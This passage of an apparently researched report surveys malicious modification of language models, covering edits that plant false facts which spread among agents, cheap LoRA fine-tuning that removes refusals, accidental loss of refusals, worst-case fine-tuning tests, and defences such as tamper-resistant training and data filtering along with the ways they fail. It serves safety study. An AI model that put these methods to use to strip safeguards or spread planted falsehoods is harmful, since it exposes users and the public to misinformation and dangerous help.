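An early study looked at what happens when an edited model talks to others. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, put five agents in a chat room. Each agent was a copy of the same model with its own name and personality. The researchers trained one agent to argue more persuasively, then used ROME to plant a false fact in it, such as the wrong sport for a baseball player.

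After three rounds of conversation, the unedited agents gave the false answer 42% of the time with Vicuna, 38% with Llama 3 8B and 51% with Gemma 7B. Offensive falsehoods spread less, at rates of 15% to 18%. The training in persuasion raised Vicuna's rate from 23% to 42%, but added only two to four percentage points for the other two models. The unedited agents also influenced the edited one. Vicuna's edited agent gave the false answer 99% of the time when questioned alone, but only 63% of the time in the group.

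The falsehoods could persist after the conversation ended. Ju and colleagues saved the chat transcripts in a database that unedited agents could search later, which is a common way to give a model memory. Agents that used these transcripts gave the false answer in 27% to 51% of cases, depending on the model and the number of passages retrieved.

Editing only partly explains this. In a preliminary test, Ju and colleagues stated the false answer in the prompt, without evidence, and Llama 3 accepted it 76% of the time and Gemma 96%. Any agent that stated the falsehood could therefore probably have spread it, whether its maker had edited it or just given it instructions. The attacker needed editing because the imagined platform controlled all the prompts, so only the weights could be changed. The study shows that such spread is possible, but its rates describe small models from 2023 and 2024,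 and every agent was required to discuss the planted fact. The rate for Vicuna also fell to 29% in a group of ten.

### Four reasons to worry

Youssef and colleagues drew on much of this work in a 2025 position paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They argue that editing appeals to malicious actors because it is accessible, affordable, effective and stealthy. They add that conditions outside the models increase the risk. An attacker can upload a doctored model under a name that resembles the original, and readers tend to trust fluent, academic-sounding text. Most of the AI laws they reviewed dealt with risks from training and its data, although the EU's AI Act addresses deliberate alteration.

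Model editing software is free, and ten edits cost a few cents. Most of the malicious experiments that Youssef and colleagues list used the cheaper methods, such as ROME and in-context editing.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* found that editing succeeds much less often under realistic conditions than ROME's near-perfect score on GPT-2 XL suggests. Even so, a 58.5% success rate may be enough for an attacker, because an average over thousands of facts underestimates what someone can achieve by repeatedly attempting one edit. Someone who wants a model to recommend a particular product can try several wordings, test each edited copy and publish the one that works.

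How easily an edit can be detected depends on what the person checking the model compares. Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3 two tests of general knowledge and two of reasoning. After a ROME edit that planted misinformation, scores on three of the tests fell by less than one percentage point, and the score on the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 62.4% to 61.1%. Edits that corrected errors had similar effects, so a checker couldn't infer an editor's intentions from these scores either.

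Mao and colleagues report equally small changes, but their results for biased edits match those of Chen and colleagues to the second decimal place, including the margins of error, so they don't appear to be independent confirmation. Ju and colleagues also found stable scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But Gemma scored about 14% both before and after the edits, below the 25% expected from guessing among the exam's four options, so its stable score can hardly show that its abilities survived.

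By contrast, Mao and colleagues found that ROME preserved only 41.7% of Llama 3's answers to unrelated questions. Both results can be true because an edit can change many answers without lowering the model's average performance. A user who tries a few exam questions would notice nothing. Someone with a copy of the original model could ask both models the same questions and would soon see differences, though these wouldn't show which fact the attacker had targeted.

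### Three objections

Youssef and colleagues address the objection that edits damage models, which would leave an attacker with a doctored copy nobody wants to use. They reply that later versions of locate-and-edit methods fixed much of the damage, and that other kinds of editing seem to avoid it. This is convincing for an attacker who wants to plant only one false claim. It is weaker on the other kinds of editing, because leaving the model intact doesn't help an attacker if the planted claim rarely appears in its answers. MEND, which isn't a locate-and-edit method, succeeded in only 33.3% of edits on QAEdit in the realistic test.

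Edited models could do harm even if few people use unofficial models. Youssef and colleagues give newsrooms and company insiders as examples, but medicine is a stronger one. Han and colleagues describe hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company, so they download an open model, fine-tune it and upload the result for other hospitals to use. One false fact inserted early in this process could reach several institutions, and busy doctors may not check each answer against the guidelines.

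But this shows only who could be exposed, not how many people are. An attacker has to persuade someone to choose the doctored copy over the original, and none of these experiments tested that step. They also didn't measure whether people who read the edited answers came to believe them. The objection is therefore still relevant to how large the risk is, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

The remaining objection is that the harms are not new. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review, reports that unedited models can reproduce familiar myths about vaccines and cancer cures, with scientific-sounding explanations. It also describes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants falsehoods in the training material instead of the weights. Youssef and colleagues answer that edits can be more targeted, more severe and harder to detect.

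Someone editing a model can target a particular drug, candidate or company, whereas an ordinary model's errors serve no one in particular. But other methods can be targeted too. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a false statement in the prompt worked better than ROME on average, and Slocum and colleagues planted deeper beliefs with LoRA than with AlphaEdit. Editing does add an easy way to put a chosen falsehood into a file that other people will download, though this is a smaller addition than the phrase "novel risk" suggests.

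### Whether editing adds dangerous skill

In all these experiments, editing changed what a model asserted, how it judged an action, or whether it refused. None tested whether an edited model became better at a dangerous task. The unsafe-behaviour category in Mao and colleagues' benchmark doesn't test this either, because its 800 cases are about moral judgement, and a model can approve of a harmful act without containing the information needed to carry it out.

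Editing is unlikely to teach a model much. The editor has to supply the new answer, so the model gains nothing that the editor didn't already know. Fu and colleagues' DynEdit method can insert long passages, which would let a model recite instructions to other people, but the editor could just as easily send them the text. A skill also involves adapting to new problems, and edited models have trouble making even a one-step inference from an inserted fact.

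Changing how a model writes code is different from planting a false claim in it. Youssef and colleagues worry that someone could alter a programming model to write insecure software. The model wouldn't have to learn anything difficult, only to use insecure practices in place of secure ones. Yet Lin and colleagues found that MEMIT could barely make a model replace one command with another, while a variant of LoRA succeeded almost every time. An attacker with this aim would probably choose fine-tuning.

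Weakened refusals pose a different risk, because they can give people access to skills that the model already has. The danger depends on what the model learned in training, so a small edit to a very capable model could be more dangerous than a large edit to a weak one. There is little evidence about this risk. Han and colleagues counted how often their edited model complied with requests it should have refused, but not whether its answers would have helped anyone cause harm. Slocum and colleagues edited the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, but they studied beliefs. The experiments on misinformation, bias and moral judgement that changed weights mostly used models about a tenth of that size.

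## How can low-rank fine-tuning be turned to harm?

The best-documented harmful use of LoRA is to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Researchers have repeatedly removed nearly all of a model's refusals with cheap fine-tuning, and training on harmless data sometimes weakens them by accident. There is much less evidence that fine-tuning makes a model better at dangerous tasks, even with a budget of a million dollars or more.

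### Refusals removed on purpose

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used one GPU and less than $200 to modify Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had put through extensive safety training. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the modified one refused 5 (0.6%). The modified model's score on MMLU was 0.63, compared with 0.62 for the original.

The count is fairly reliable because a person read every answer from the modified model and also searched for stock refusal phrases. The modified model refused only about 12 of 103 questions about copyright, the subject missing from the training data. On another test, the original Llama 2 models still refused 35% to 55% of requests when a simple prompting trick was used. But Lermen and colleagues measured only whether the modified model answered, not whether its answers would have helped anyone do harm.

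Newer models have been no more resistant. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests that used LoRA to tune Llama and Qwen models on data in which 5% of the examples were explicitly harmful. The tuned models complied with 94% to 96% of harmful requests, so the harmless 95% of the data gave them almost no protection. OpenAI got a similar result when it used reinforcement learning on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The training brought the model's refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

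Attackers have little need to fine-tune away refusals in some leading open models of 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

### Refusals lost by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two models on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst score rose every time:

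| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0 | 18.8 |

The accidental damage was much smaller than the damage from deliberately harmful training, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 91.8%. The Llama 2 results come from full fine-tuning, not LoRA. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues note that fine-tuning is now routine and that most well-meaning developers probably don't know it has made their models less safe.

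Cao, Lyu and colleagues (November 2026) found the same problem with LoRA in a much larger test, described in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using LoRA for 120 of the fine-tunes. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138.

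The kind of data made a large difference. On the seven main models, LoRA training on general instructions or coding instructions weakened refusals in 54 of 63 runs. Training on school maths problems or medical exam questions did so in 3 of 42, all on the same model. This suggests that the clinic's adapter for medical notes is probably less risky than an adapter for an all-purpose assistant. But results also varied by chance. Repeating a run with the same model and data but a different random seed typically changed compliance by 5 points, and once by 26. A company that retrains its adapter would therefore have to test it again each time.

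Some of the reported damage may be measurement error. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on harmless tasks, then asked the models 1,840 questions from safety tests. Some models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, marked many of these replies as unsafe, although they gave the user no help.

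On the tasks with checkable answers, harmfulness tended to rise during the first passes through the data and then fall. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. In the 2026 survey, harmless LoRA training raised one small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

This objection does little to weaken the findings of Cao and colleagues. Their main judge, another AI model, could label an answer as incoherent instead of harmful, and a second judge from a different model family agreed with it about whether the model had complied in 98.7% of the LoRA answers. Harmless training can therefore weaken refusals substantially, though it doesn't always. A developer has to read some of the answers to know what a bad safety score means.

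### Whether LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA preserved refusals less well than full fine-tuning in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, even though LoRA changes less of the model and usually forgets less. LLaVA's developers had fine-tuned an existing text model, Vicuna, on the same data in two ways, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights.

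That data turned out to contain harmful material. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples, and Zong and colleagues retrained both versions without the ones they had identified. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests:

| Model size | Vicuna (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | Full, cleaned data (%) | LoRA, cleaned data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.3 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
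| 13 billion | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA picked up the harmful examples faster because it learns more readily from a small number of examples. LoRA's disadvantage nearly disappeared when the data was cleaned, which supports this explanation. On a second test of 200 unsafe prompts, though, the larger LoRA model still answered 10.5% after cleaning, compared with 6.5% for full fine-tuning, a difference of eight answers.

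Cao and colleagues found a larger difference in the other direction: full fine-tuning led to more compliance with harmful requests than LoRA did. After fine-tuning on the same three harmless datasets, compliance in Llama 3.1 8B was 34% to 59% with LoRA and 54% to 84% with full fine-tuning. In Qwen3 8B, it was 23% to 34% with LoRA and 41% to 71% with full fine-tuning.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Zong and colleagues' first comparison used data that included harmful examples, while Cao and colleagues used ordinary harmless data. Cao and colleagues also put adapters only on the attention matrices, where Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learns less well. Their LoRA models may have kept more of their refusal behavior partly because they had changed less overall. On this evidence, LoRA is neither a safeguard nor a special hazard, and the contents of the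 training data deserve more attention.

### Refusals added with LoRA

Developers can also use LoRA to train a model to refuse harmful requests. This matters most for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, and restoring them with full fine-tuning tends to make it worse at reasoning. Researchers call this loss the "safety tax".

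Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, largely avoided that drawback. They trained three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful questions paired with refusals. Even at rank 1, LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their scores in maths, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also found that LoRA could add refusals with little loss of general performance, even when the training data contained only safety examples.

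Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a simplified model based on linear regression. Suppose that refusing needs an update of rank r₀, that the user chooses a higher rank r, and that the ability to be preserved depends on D independent directions. The damage to that ability is then roughly:

damage ∝ (r − r₀) / D

If refusing needs rank 1 and the user chooses rank 16, the excess rank is 15. That excess does a hundredth as much damage to an ability that uses 1,000 directions as to one that uses 10. Reasoning seems to use many directions. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman added refusals to an ordinary chat model and the aim was to preserve its ability to follow instructions, LoRA lost its advantage, as the theory predicts.

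If an update as small as a rank-one adapter can make a model refuse requests, an update of about the same size can probably remove those refusals. Anyone who downloads the weights can try this.

### Why so small a change is enough

A model can stop refusing requests without learning anything new. Earlier work cited by Xue and Mirzasoleiman traced refusal to one or a few directions in a model's internal vectors, so a rank-one update may be enough to remove it.

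Experiments by Cao and colleagues show where the change takes place. They used probes, simple formulas that use the numbers in a model's internal vector to score how harmful a request is. They fitted the probes on each original model and then applied them, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. One set of probes used the vector at the last token of the user's request. The other used the vector at the last token before the answer, after the formatting that marks the start of the model's turn.

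They measured how well a probe told the two kinds of request apart by its separation:

d′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless requests) / spread of the scores

At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38%, compared with 87% for the others. In the models with weakened refusals, the gap between the averages had shrunk to 0.53 of its original size and the spread had grown by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the measured 38%.

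So the models still separated harmful from harmless requests internally, but the difference was much weaker at the point where they began to answer. Across all 138 models, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87). In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, half the separation was already gone an eighth of the way through training.

This is strong evidence that the training didn't erase the distinction. It is weaker evidence about cause, because a probe can show that a vector contains information without showing that the model uses it. But it fits the other results. An update that weakens one late step can change thousands of answers but almost none of the model's knowledge, which is also why general test scores are a poor measure of whether the model still refuses.

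### OpenAI's worst-case test

Making a model more capable is a separate task from removing its refusals. OpenAI made the most thorough public attempt before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, to find out how dangerous the model could become. Using a method they call malicious fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area.

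They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget, but unable to build such a model from scratch. Even one million dollars is 5,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent, and would pay for about 346,000 hours on an H100 at Runpod's price.

The training was mostly reinforcement learning. For biology, the model practised on specialist questions while using a web browser, and for cybersecurity, on puzzles from hacking competitions. Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

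| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests | Similar overall | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 |
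| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The biology scores rose substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to removing refusals and to the browser rather than to new knowledge. On the long written answers, the released model scored about 0% because it refused, while the trained model scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. On finding errors in protocols, the trained model still fell short of the expert baseline of 54%, despite training aimed at that weakness.

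Training for cybersecurity raised scores on the professional puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and browsing helped with only 4% of the tasks. Most failures came from general problems such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Letting the model try again would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the puzzles would take 367 attempts at each one.

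OpenAI's description of the method does not specify whether the training updated all the weights or only an adapter, so the result cannot be treated as a measurement of LoRA. It is more useful as a rough upper bound on what cheap low-rank training could have done to the same model with the tools of the time, because someone with one rented GPU and a few hundred dollars would have had far less computing power, poorer data and less experience than OpenAI's staff.

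The bound would probably hold even if OpenAI had trained every weight. Thinking Machines Lab found that low-rank adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, so an attacker's main obstacles would be data, skill and computing time rather than the adapters' low rank. But the bound isn't strict. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their software tools basic, and that further pretraining on dangerous material might have added more capability. OpenAI also had an interest in a reassuring result, although an outside group, SecureBio, took part in some of the biology tests.

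The comparison with other open models is also biased, but against gpt-oss. OpenAI trained only its own model for harm and tested the others largely as their developers had released them. If it had put the same effort into DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss's lead in the table might have shrunk or disappeared.

### The safety gap

Tests of a model as released can badly underestimate what it could do after modification. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, define this "safety gap" as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Effective dangerous capability is the ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests.

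No public test measures this directly, since it would have to contain the dangerous answers. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiplied two other measurements. One was a model's accuracy, a, on harmless multiple-choice questions about related science. The other was its compliance, c, the share of dangerous requests it agreed to answer. With 0 for the original model and 1 for the modified one, the gap is:

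gap = a₁c₁ − a₀c₀

They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original Llama models to as much as 95%. If accuracy stays the same, the formula simplifies to:

gap = a(c₁ − c₀)

Larger models have a larger gap because they answer more of the questions correctly. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest. If compliance went from 5% to 95% in both, the gap would be 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one.

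Those figures probably understate the growth. Each question had four options, so a model guessing at random would still score about 25%. Subtracting that baseline and rescaling gives corrected scores of about 40% for the small model and 80% for the large one. The gap would then double, from 0.36 to 0.72.

The proxy has other weaknesses. If a model does worse on real dangerous questions than on the harmless ones, the product is too high. Multiple-choice scores can also miss damage from fine-tuning, which lowered the quality of the models' written answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. A method that changes the weights without training caused almost no such loss. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, but the gap grew with size in both.

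A model with a small safety gap can still be dangerous. If it complies with every request as released, c₀ and c₁ are equal and the gap is zero, however much the model knows. GLM-5.2 came close to this on SaferAI's tasks. The score after modification is therefore a better guide to danger than the gap, which mainly measures how much capability the safeguards were blocking.

### The base model sets most of the danger

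Together, these results suggest that the danger of a modified model depends mainly on the model the attacker started with. Removing refusals costs little and works at every size tested, so modified models differ mainly in the knowledge and skill they gained from the developer's pretraining and later training.

OpenAI's test also supports this. OpenAI used a large budget and expert staff to train its model, but this raised the model's biology scores mostly by giving access to what it already knew or could look up, and it hardly improved the model's hacking. If training on that scale adds so little, a cheap adapter trained on similar material will rarely make a weak model dangerous.

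This argument has limits. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and solve problems before the test, so it had less room to improve than a less trained model might. Biderman and colleagues found that fine-tuning, including LoRA, can add programming skill when there is enough good data. It could also add skill in a dangerous subject, especially if the developer had filtered that subject out of the pretraining data and someone restored it through fine-tuning. No study described here measured how much dangerous capability LoRA alone can add to a current model.

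For now, an attacker would probably gain more by switching to a better model than by training an old one further. So the quality of the best open model matters more than any particular method of modifying it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that quality for cyberattacks. It found that the leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

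The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps in a row, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it is based on fewer simulations. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which is an open model, and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

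Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026.

In AISI's tests, neither the open models' refusals nor the effort of removing them would have hindered an attacker much. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after testers repeated the request a few times.

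An even stronger open model, Kimi K3, appeared the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, covers the model, which its Chinese developer, Moonshot, was about to release with open weights. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models were still well ahead, reaching step 28.5 on average.

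These results make several conclusions from 2025 out of date. Wallace and colleagues reported that no model they tested could complete a simulated network attack without hints. An open model can now finish a long one unaided, although the simulations differ, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected networks, not to well-defended ones.

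OpenAI's finding that its modified model stayed below o3 is also no longer a useful ceiling for open models. It was a reasonable judgement at the time about gpt-oss's marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models already allow. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases, each adding a little risk, could together reach a dangerous level. Between June and July 2026, the average attacker's best option improved by six simulation steps with no fine-tuning required, whereas OpenAI's dedicated training a year earlier had produced no clear gain in hacking.

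The newer tests measured released models, not the effect of modifying them, so they don't overturn OpenAI's narrower finding that extra training added little to the cyber skills of gpt-oss. They also didn't cover biology. OpenAI's 2025 comparison remains the most detailed evidence here on what deliberate training can add in biology, but the open models it compared against are now more than a year old.

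## Can harmful modification be prevented or detected?

Developers can make harmful fine-tuning slower and more expensive, but no known safeguard stops a determined person who has the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The most durable protection so far is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers has more options because it controls the training. Detecting a change afterwards is fairly easy with a copy of the original model but hard without one.

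### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training alternates many times between a simulated attacker and a defender. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, and the defender then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage.

Suppose a model had a single weight and refused harmful requests whenever that weight was above 0. Ordinary safety training might leave the weight at 1, and a fine-tuning attack that lowered it by 3 would remove the refusals. Training against a simulation of that attack would push the weight above 3. But an attacker who trained for twice as long might lower it by 6, so the protection depends on how closely the simulated attack matches the real one.

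Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed the best-known early version, TAR. It starts with a model that already has some safeguard and minimises:

λ₁ · average of L_safe(θ + δ) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and δ is the change that a simulated attack makes to them. L_safe is high when the attacked model behaves unsafely, and TAR averages it over several attacks. L_keep is high when the model loses ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two losses. Accounting for how δ depends on θ would require backpropagating through every step of the attack, so TAR treats δ as fixed when it calculates each update.

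The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. Earlier work had rewarded the model for raising the attacker's loss. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the loss then rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker later brought it back down. To protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the model for staying uncertain, with its probability spread over many possible next tokens. This held the simulated attacker back for the whole run. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of them absent from its training, and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

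Many tamper-resistance defences failed when other researchers tested them. According to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed lasts only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Two defences from 2026 try to do better. TAR has to compute a fresh attack for every update, which makes long simulated attacks too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs a longer attack, saves the resulting δ and trains the model against it for up to 1,000 updates before running another. The defender's loss is:

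½ L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ L_safe(θ)

The second term keeps the model safe when nobody has attacked it.

The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights. After an attack, the PATCHER model gave fully harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training and 91.2% for TAR. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, but this comparison comes from the developers of a rival method. Computing a new δ every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 lowered PATCHER's rate to 8.8%. PATCHER's basic version took 2.25 times as long to train as ordinary safety training, and a version that ran the attack and defence in parallel took 1.55 times as long.

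PATCHER's protection was weaker against unfamiliar attacks. When the harmful examples came from a second source, the figure rose to 37.1%, still well below the 70.4% for ordinary safety training. With a third source, it was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and a real attacker chooses both the source and the amount of data.

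Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, took a different approach with a method called BECON. Instead of simulating a long attack, it changes the shape of the attacker's loss so that training makes slow progress. The theory starts with a simple bowl-shaped loss. If the bowl is steep in one direction and almost flat in another, a step small enough for the steep direction barely moves along the flat one. The condition number κ is the strongest curvature divided by the weakest. For a standard step size, the distance to the bottom of the bowl after t steps obeys:

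(distance after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · (starting distance)²

After 100 steps, the right-hand side is 0.003% of its starting value if κ is 10, but 90% if κ is 1,000. Earlier researchers had concluded that a large κ would slow attackers down. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the formula gives only an upper limit, so the loss may fall much faster than the formula guarantees, particularly if it is steep near the released weights. BECON therefore also flattens the harmful loss around those weights, so that the attacker's first steps gain little.

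Flattening reduced harmful answers more than raising κ did. After training on a simulated customer's data that included some harmful examples, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 23.9% of test prompts. Raising κ alone cut this to 20.1%, flattening alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues then let an attacker train Llama 2 7B on harmful examples alone, using LoRA. They compared BECON with TAR and with RepNoise, an earlier method that scrambles a model's internal vectors for harmful text. The table shows the share of harmful answers afterwards:

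| Passes through the harmful data | TAR (%) | RepNoise (%) | BECON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

With enough training, all three defences give almost the same result. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. A hundred passes take 20 times as much computation as five, but a short LoRA run needs so little that this is hardly an obstacle. BECON also lowered the model's score on a school science test from 76.3% to 71.7%, though its score on a broader exam barely changed.

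### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. If a model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without text about dual-use biology.

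The filter had two stages. First, software checked every document against a list of technical terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. Second, a small classifier determined which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

In the main phase of training, the word list alone removed 8.4% of the documents for both types of filtered model. In a shorter final phase, the list alone removed 9.4% of the documents for one type, while the list and classifier together removed 5.0% for the other. A crude list removes a lot of harmless biology text, which O'Brien and colleagues accepted to miss as little dangerous text as possible.

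O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects related to biological threats. The questions are harmless and serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model can beat chance without knowing the subject, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On the harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on general tests outside biology.

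O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by training them further on scientific text about the missing subjects, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. This fits the earlier evidence that teaching a model new facts takes a much larger update than getting it to use facts it has already learned.

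Circuit breaking, one of those rival safeguards, trains LoRA adapters to scramble the internal vectors that harmful text produces. Before any attack, it performed slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. But harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid it, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Filtering would therefore also protect against a company accidentally undoing the safeguard when it adapts the model for its own use.

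Ten thousand steps is a record for this kind of test but still a modest amount of training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 at the H100 price given earlier. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost. They argue that good training data is the real obstacle, because the benchmark and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This is plausible for a lone amateur but less so for a group with money and expert staff. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the harm it could do.

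Filtered models can still use information in their prompts, as in the earlier textbook example. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading a particular paper's abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail to answer the questions even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt.

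How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the right document can also read it without a model's help. Human experts search for technical information better than novices do, so Casper and colleagues ask whether a model with expert knowledge might also use a search tool better than a filtered one. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

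O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about the same subjects. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific documents to include errors, then mixed these into the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that the errors, written separately for each document, were too inconsistent to teach a coherent belief.

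### Where filtering fails

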